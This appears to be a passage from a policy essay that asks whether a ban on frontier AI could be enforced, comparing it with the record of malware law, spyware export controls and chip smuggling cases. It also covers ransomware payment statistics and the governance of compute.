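Two more rounds followed in 2026. In June, police and their private partners acted against 326 servers, recovered 27 million stolen logins and restricted more than €41 million in cryptocurrency, according to Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026), which carried Europol's statement. In November, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

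Both rounds targeted StealC, another password stealer. It was one of the main targets in June, and five months later the police found 102 more of its servers to dismantle. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* noted that DanaBot had also come back after an earlier Endgame action took it down. Servers are cheap to rent and malware developers keep their source code, so a gang whose members are still free can rebuild.

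The malware disrupted in November also included Gootloader, which infects computers through fake legal documents. Otto cites US Justice Department figures of at least 25,000 infected computers and about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. Gootloader had therefore operated for about eight years, which the Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) attributes to a complicated way of working that the criminals kept changing.

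### What ransomware payments show

Victims usually pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies have public ledgers. Ransomware is therefore one of the few crimes with a yearly estimate of its takings. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis (2026) traced $820 million in payments in 2025, down 8 percent from $892 million in 2024.

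That fall is probably not real. Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, keeps finding more payments after each year ends, so its first estimate is always too low. The table shows its estimates for the past five years.

| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
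| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | $900 million or more expected |

The 8 percent fall compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised estimate for 2024. If we compare the first estimates for both years, payments rose by about 1 percent. The fall from 2023 to 2024 is more convincing because it is still 29 percent after the revision.

Enforcement can take some of the credit for that. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) found that payments to LockBit dropped by about 79 percent in the second half of 2024, after the police operation. But another leading group, ALPHV, shut down in March 2024 after apparently stealing its affiliates' money, so the police were not the only reason ransomware groups had a bad year. Payments also fell by 42 percent in 2022 but more than doubled in 2023, a rise that would need explaining if police action had caused the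 earlier fall. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* attributes the 2022 fall to a major drop in attacks.

The FBI's operation against the Hive group is easier to credit because the FBI could name the victims it had helped. Its agents got into Hive's network in July 2022 and spent six months quietly giving victims the keys to decrypt their files. The FBI said this had saved them from $130 million in ransom demands. The true saving was smaller, because many victims would have refused to pay or bargained the price down.

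The clearest change is that a smaller share of victims now pay ransoms. Chainalysis estimates that 28 percent paid in 2025, which it calls potentially the lowest share ever. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) reports that the payment rate in cases negotiated by the security firm GuidePoint was below 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Chainalysis credits the decline partly to international police action, but also to better incident response and pressure from regulators. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* adds that victims have learned that criminals often break their promise to delete stolen data. Police helped expose this by seizing LockBit's servers, which still held data from victims who had paid.

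Attacks have not become rarer. Gangs claimed 50 percent more victims on their websites in 2025 than in 2024. These claims are unreliable because some gangs repost old victims or each other's. Inflated claims would also make the share of victims who paid look lower than it is. But other counts also rose. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* recorded 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, 45 percent more than a year earlier, and *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reported new highs in the third quarter.

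Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access to ransomware gangs. If takedowns had made this access scarce, its price should have risen. Instead, the average price fell by 69 percent, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the firm Darkweb IQ quoted by Chainalysis. Access to the most valuable networks still sells at a premium, so the average partly reflects a large number of cheap, low-quality offers. Even so, the size of the fall suggests that takedowns have not made access scarce.

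I read these figures the same way as Chainalysis, which concludes in its report that the disruptions raised attackers' costs without drastically reducing the number of attacks. As many as 85 extortion groups were active in 2025, many of them small, whereas a few large groups used to dominate.

### State hackers and export controls

Criminal law has even less effect on government hackers. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, but none has stood trial. The charges do make it harder for their governments to deny responsibility, and they restrict where the accused can travel. Sanctions on companies that host malware may do more, because state-linked hackers and ordinary criminals often rent from the same companies, according to Chainalysis.

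Governments can also buy malware that they can't build themselves. By the early 2010s several companies were selling spyware to police and intelligence agencies, some of which used it against journalists and dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western states (plus Russia) that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Members agree to require a licence for exporting listed items, but they do not have to ban them.

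The drafters knew that a control on spyware itself would apply to every victim who carried an infected phone across a border, so they instead controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. Researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. Someone who reports a flaw to the software's maker has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher might therefore have needed a licence to warn a company in another country.

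When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and did not go ahead. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew because of legal complications from a hacking contest in Japan that awards researchers prizes for reporting flaws. The United States took the issue back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States issued its own rules in 2021, and they took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

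The controls have had some effect where a government wanted to use them. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The company became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023. But a government that favours a sale can license it. Israel, where several of the leading spyware companies are based, is not a member of the arrangement but bases its own controls on the same list. Its defence ministry licensed the exports of NSO Group, the best known of these companies.

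### NSO Group and the spyware market

NSO makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it without a licence. The listing hurt NSO, which was already deep in debt. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped its plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. In March 2023 President Biden prohibited federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights.

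Meanwhile, WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, had sued NSO after NSO used a flaw in the app's calling feature to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices in May 2019. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge found in December 2024 that NSO had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025. The judge then limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. The whole award was therefore roughly $3,200 per device, a modest deterrent.

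The permanent injunction was more valuable than the damages. It bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, creating accounts on the service, or building or selling anything that works with it, and requires NSO to destroy the code it already has (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). In June 2026 Meta went back to court, alleging that it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick people into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026).

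The judge refused to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's evidence was that one of its investigators had found 23 new accounts with technical and behavioural "signatures" that Meta associated with NSO. Meta would not reveal how he had recognised them, because spyware companies could use the details to avoid detection. The judge said WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by giving so little detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

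The judge found only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the injunction. A lawyer at Access Now, a digital rights group, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That seems too strong, because courts can hear evidence in private, but WhatsApp might reasonably worry about showing its methods even to NSO's lawyers. WhatsApp needed much less evidence to detect and block a violation than to have NSO punished for it.

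Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice. Governments that sign up promise to control exports, oversee their own agencies' use of spyware and consider past abuses when buying. The code has no inspectors or penalties, and Israel did not sign the process's founding declaration.

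The spyware market has kept growing despite these measures. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries in the 2025 edition of its spyware survey, up from 435 in 42 countries a year earlier, though part of the increase comes from better research into companies that already existed. The survey also found that the United States had become the largest source of investors, and in October 2025 an American group bought control of NSO. The US government had by then punished other spyware sellers, including the Intellexa consortium, but in December 2025 it lifted sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa. The Entity List and the court case made business harder for NSO, but its customers could still buy spyware from other companies.

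### How long intruders go unnoticed

In 2019 hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texan company whose software helps large organisations manage their networks. From March 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers updates that contained the hackers' code. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the hackers then spied on about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

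Nobody raised the alarm until December 2020, when the security firm FireEye, then Mandiant's parent, investigated a breach of its own network. One clue was that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a SolarWinds server in May 2020 and called in outside experts, but they did not work out what it meant. By December, the code had been on the systems of some of the best-defended organisations in the world for nine months.

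Most intrusions are detected much faster. Mandiant found that the median time between an intruder getting in and somebody noticing was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. Fixed Intel puts the 2015 median at 146 days, so defenders have improved greatly since then.

But the median combines two different kinds of intruder. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, and in 44 percent of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the attack from the attacker. Spies want to stay hidden, and the median for espionage was 122 days. Intrusions involving one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), spies favour network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, the logs showing how it got in are gone.

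Even 122 days is an underestimate. Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody has found, and the best-hidden ones never enter its figures.

Victims found the evidence themselves in 52 percent of all Mandiant's cases. Outsiders such as the police or a security company told them in 34 percent, and the attackers did so in the other 14 percent. Outsiders tend to raise the alarm later, after a median of 25 days, compared with nine when the victim does, according to longform.social.

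In nearly all these cases, the discovery began on a victim's computer or network. Malware has to run on other people's machines, and the owners have good reason to look for it and complain. Once one victim finds a copy, security companies can search for the same code on millions of other machines. Investigators can also trace its connections back to the criminals' servers, which is how many of the takedowns began. A covert AI project may not leave this kind of evidence, because it need not touch anyone else's computer.

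Malware that its author keeps private leaves investigators very little to find. The US National Security Agency kept a tool for breaking into Windows computers, later known as EternalBlue, for more than five years, and used it sparingly enough that no target exposed it. Microsoft learned of the flaw it exploited only in early 2017, when the agency, fearing the tool had been stolen, warned the company. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool that April, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers.

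## Where the comparison between malware and frontier AI holds

The argument that a ban on AI would fail because bans on malware have failed goes as follows:

1. Governments ban malware.
2. People still make it and use it.
3. AI is software too.
4. A ban on AI would therefore fail as well.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* adds a warning that the world might end up with superintelligence anyway, but "controlled by bad humans".

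Few governments have banned malware code itself, and nobody needs a licence to buy a laptop or learn programming. The record of malware law is therefore poor evidence about whether a ban could work by controlling what developers need to start.

Encryption is a better example for the critics. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) recounts that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong versions away from civilians. A contributor to the online discussion *What could a policy banning AGI look like* notes that export rules made it illegal to send such software abroad but didn't prevent it. When Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The government failed to control the code because the program was small and every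 copy worked as well as the original.

The second step is true, but a law can do some good without eliminating the crime. Police takedowns have raised attackers' costs without drastically reducing the number of attacks. Whether a similar record would count as failure for AI depends on how much harm a single violation does.

The third step is true of a finished model, but it leaves out what developers need to make one.

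### Writing malware and training a model

A competent programmer can write malware privately on a laptop, and it usually takes up no more than a few megabytes. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips running for months. The chips alone would cost about $600 million for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and an evader would also have to house, power and cool them. All of this leaves physical traces that writing malware does not, and inspectors can look for them before the model exists.

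Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Inspectors can detect training because it needs large facilities that use a lot of power. Governments can deny advanced chips to particular buyers. Officials can also count the operations used in training, which gives them a rough measure of what a model can do. Malware has none of these properties.

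Critics can reply that this depends on where the law sets its limit. A successful ransomware gang could afford the roughly $600,000 of chips needed to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower the limit, the more training resembles writing malware, and a safe limit has to fall as algorithms improve. Developers might also spread a large training run over many small sites to avoid registration, a possibility that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines.

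The number of people able to break the law also matters. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, offers a guess that if publishing new AI algorithms were a crime, about 99.9 percent of people and almost every company would obey, and the police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. If a malware law did equally well and ten million people could write malware, ten thousand of them would still be willing to. But if only 100 organisations could train a forbidden model, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of defying the law, the chance that any of them did would be just under 10 percent.

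This example makes the ban look easier to enforce than it would be, because the organisations most able to train frontier models include the governments and companies that want them most. Even so, intelligence agencies can watch 100 organisations individually, which nobody can do with ten million programmers.

Legitimate uses complicate both kinds of ban. The legitimate users of malware are mostly security professionals, whereas more than a billion people use AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, would let people keep existing tools such as ChatGPT, and would exempt medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". A ban with these exemptions would disrupt ordinary users much less, but it would be harder to enforce. The data centres running ChatGPT would still hold chips that could train its successor, so inspectors couldn't treat a building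 full of AI chips as evidence of a crime.

Malware is usually discovered because its victims complain, but a covert training run has no victims while it is under way. Inspectors therefore have to search for it, and they can look for the building, power supply and staff it uses.

### How much failure a ban can tolerate

Almost everyone would call a law that halved malware attacks a success. But if a ban stopped only five of ten companies that would otherwise have built superintelligence, it would have failed if its supporters are right that any one of these systems could kill everyone. The critics are therefore right that an AI ban has to meet a standard that malware law has never come close to meeting.

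Supporters can reply that a violation need not cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. The draft treaty sets its limit low so that a training run slightly above it should still be harmless. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow, and no disaster followed. Inspectors who missed a run of that size but caught a much larger one would still have served the treaty's purpose. The number of violations a ban can survive therefore depends on how far the legal limit is below the point where models become dangerous. Nobody knows how large that gap is, and better algorithms keep reducing it.

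If a critic doubts that superintelligence would be catastrophic, they should object that a ban is too burdensome rather than that some projects would escape it. On their view, a ban that stopped nine projects out of ten would work about as well as most laws do. Mindplex's worry about bad humans is more relevant. Unlike one more malware gang, the only group with a superintelligence might dominate everyone else. Catching most of the violators would then make things worse in one respect, because it would remove the last one's competitors.

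### Once the weights exist

The comparison with malware gets much stronger when training ends, because the result is a file. The weights of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. That is roughly a million times the size of a typical piece of malware, but it still fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a fast home connection can download it in about three hours. The size might help a company notice a thief copying weights from its network, but it hardly hinders people from sharing a model that is already public.

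Running a frontier model takes more equipment than running malware. The WannaCry ransomware ran on ordinary office computers, whereas Kimi K3 needs 18 H100s just to hold its weights in the chips' own memory. This is slightly more than the 16 that the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring, though newer chips with more memory could fit under the limit. A copied frontier model therefore can't spread from one office computer to the next as a worm does, but anyone who can rent a small cluster can use it.

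Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the cost of using AI models in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which anyone can download. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through, but someone who could never afford to train such a model can afford to try it hundreds of times.

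A company that keeps its weights private can monitor its customers, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options, since users can strip out the safeguards and run copies where nobody can watch. The British draft bill would have courts confiscate the weights after a conviction, but that only works if nobody else has a copy.

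A developer can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Forkast, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. If distillation works well enough, a model's owner has to monitor what customers do with its answers as well as guard its weights.

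### Removing an ability before release

A developer can still change a model it is about to release until the weights leave its control. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 that received much more training.

Moonshot had noticed that its model was getting better at hacking as training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the company traced this ability to security material in the general training data and to a set of security exercises in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

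It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 solved only 33.3 percent.

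The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Cancelling much more would have harmed the model's ordinary abilities, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

Moonshot wanted its published models to stay behind the best private ones, and it said that K3.1 Pro was weaker at hacking than models that had been on sale for at least three months. Outside test results fit that claim. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. But no downloadable model had reached that level before, so the release still made stronger hacking tools available to everyone.

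It is encouraging that Moonshot measured a dangerous ability and reduced it before publication. But Moonshot itself chose the test, decided how much of the ability to remove and judged the result acceptable. It announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. A regulator that first heard of the model from the announcement would have had 12 days to object, after which an objection would have been useless.

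### Is AI just computing?

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, thinks the idea of governing AI rests on a mistake. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing and that no clear line separates the two. In *It's just distributed computing*, he examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that they would require control of data, computing power, networks and software all at once, which he calls "total control of distributed computing".

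Mueller would regulate particular uses instead. In an interview for AI lab TL;DR's *Why Regulating AI Misses the Point*, he says that facial recognition should be dealt with by regulating police practice. Malware law works in roughly this way, punishing break-ins but leaving programming alone. This approach suits harms that a court can deal with afterwards. Mueller finds it sufficient partly because he doesn't expect an all-powerful autonomous AI. Someone who does expect one will want to stop it before anybody uses it.

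The main reply to Mueller is that frontier training depends on a small and unusual part of the world's computing. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* estimates that Nvidia has 88 percent of the market for graphics chips used in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them. Even if AI and other software are the same thing in principle, a rule that applied to these chips could leave phones, laptops and most servers alone, because regulators can count chips such as Nvidia's H100 without defining AI.

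Mueller also objects that a pause would need "systematic surveillance" of computing worldwide. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander rejects a similar charge against a plan that would let the United States and China know where all the AI chips are. Alexander's argument is stronger as long as training needs large numbers of specialised chips, because a register of data centre equipment burdens the equipment's owners but doesn't reveal what people do on their own computers.

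If that condition stops holding, Mueller will be right. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies dominate chipmaking is already running out. Meters built into the chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

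The concentration of chips also only partly answers Mueller's objection about states. He argues that even reliable detection would leave complying governments with no way to force a large country to stop, in a passage quoted in a 2026 article by his research group, the Internet Governance Project. The group had earlier tried to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that working out what to do was easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

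Chips give governments some leverage that they never had over malware, because governments can refuse to supply chips to a country that stays outside an agreement. That should work on a country that has to import its chips, but much less well on one that can make its own.

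## Export controls and the tracking of AI chips

Refusing chips to anyone who won't accept inspection requires knowing where the chips go. Tracking them is fairly easy while they are being made, because a handful of companies handle nearly all of them, but it gets much harder once they are inside servers that are for sale.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

TSMC makes the processors for frontier chips using lithography machines from ASML, which print tiny patterns on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. Each processor needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies produce. TSMC then joins the processor and its memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company can do this at a comparable scale. Server makers build the finished chips into computers, usually eight or more per computer,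 and sell the computers directly or through resellers.

| Stage | Main firms | What an inspector can count | How chips can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Machines the size of a bus | Hard to hide, though China has legally bought older models |
| Chipmaking | TSMC | Wafers | A customer conceals who the chips are for |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks | A buyer uses the stacks in other chips |
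| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips | Few opportunities |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Foxconn, Quanta | Serial numbers | Staff sell to front companies |
| Resale | Many distributors and brokers | Invoices and customs forms | False paperwork, shipment through third countries |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, smaller cloud companies | Installed chips | The owner moves the chips or rents them to someone else |

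Packaging is the best stage at which to count AI chips, because the chips are complete and one company still has nearly all of them. But a correct count doesn't help if the customer lies about who the chips are for. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which it then stopped supplying.

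Most known losses happen later, between the server maker and the data centre. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because they underestimate how smugglers combine tactics. It proposes that the US government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies and digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper ones. The shipping companies would have to report to the export agency.

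### How the American controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets one. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, so the controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia responded to the first version of the rules by designing slower chips for China, and BIS tightened the rules a year later to cover most of those chips.

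The controls have changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The Trump administration also allowed some sales to China. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

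Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that chip deliveries to China were still negligible in July because Beijing was also scrutinising the sales. In August, China began granting its own import licences to companies including ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

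Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the three months to 25 October, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price that Scher and colleagues' treaty draft implies, that sum would buy about 77,000 chips, nearly four times as many as Parshall thinks a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments, but she did not say why or whether they would resume.

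Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. By 8 December the House version of the annual defence bill included three bills on chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with tracking.

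### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nobody has a reliable count of the controlled AI chips smuggled into China. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds would be smuggled in that year, or plausibly the low thousands (CNAS, 2023). Its estimate for 2024 was far higher. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine...*, 2025).

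Grunewald and Fist combined public evidence, such as press investigations, in a probabilistic model. Because that evidence is uncertain, the top of the model's range is more than ten times the bottom. It would be a mistake to treat the estimate of 140,000 chips as a count.

Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025, the total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself. Epoch AI says this is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some smuggling must have gone unnoticed.

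SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the power draw that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, that would be around 1.5 million H100s, or five times Epoch AI's total. SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after the period Epoch AI covers, but it seems unlikely that smuggling grew fivefold in that time. The two estimates probably count different things, and at least one could be badly wrong.

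Court cases give firmer evidence about individual schemes:

- In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced a case over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. One businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had already pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, as Choudhury (2026) reported in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*.
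- In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries.
- In December 2026 the New York prosecutors added a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers.

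At Scher and colleagues' server price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought about 80,000 chips if it had all been spent on servers. The charges are still allegations, but one scheme of that size makes CNAS's median estimate look plausible.

The same case shows how an inspection can fail. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly sent the real servers to China and showed American inspectors replicas. An inspector who only counts boxes in a warehouse would not detect the substitution.

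Hsu's scheme began in October 2024, and Hsu pleaded guilty a year later. That is more than twice as long as the longest training run Parshall thinks worth starting at today's pace. Investigators who took that long would usually reach a covert project after it had finished its model, though prosecutors might reasonably consider a year quick.

BIS is also small for a job of this size. In 2024 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many of the alleged shipments passed. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce the rules it issued in November. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has seldom led to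 criminal or civil penalties. The recent prosecutions are an improvement, but a smuggler in 2024 had good reason to expect to go unpunished.

### Rented chips, subsidiaries and Chinese-made chips

A company that can rent restricted chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. Until November 2026 the controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who bought them, so a Chinese developer could train a model on restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. BIS now disputes whether some of these arrangements were ever legal, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims contestable.

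The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, so the industry evidently takes it seriously.

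"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At Parshall's rate, a customer who rented slightly fewer H100s than that could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, in just under three weeks. In two years, the customer could reach almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is low enough to interfere with frontier training, but a treaty that relied on it would miss most of the runs the treaty prohibited.

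The rule adds up computing across data centres that operate as a linked network. It is less clear how it applies to a customer who rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected companies. Ansari warns that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several providers or countries, so that no provider sees the whole project.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are also exempt. BIS considers them harmless, and they probably are. But they run on the same chips as language models, so the data centre's operator has to find out whether a customer who claims to be running a recommender system really is.

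The controls classify a foreign subsidiary by where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Singapore branch of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. But proving who the parent is can be difficult. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Partly for this reason, the new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

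American export licences don't cover chips that China designs and makes itself. Huawei designs the best-known ones, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them with older lithography machines because ASML isn't allowed to sell its most advanced models to China. The United States can slow this production by restricting machines, parts and servicing, but it can't learn from its licensing records how many chips SMIC makes or who gets them.

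### What an unknown owner means

Epoch AI used public sources to trace all but 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to specific companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

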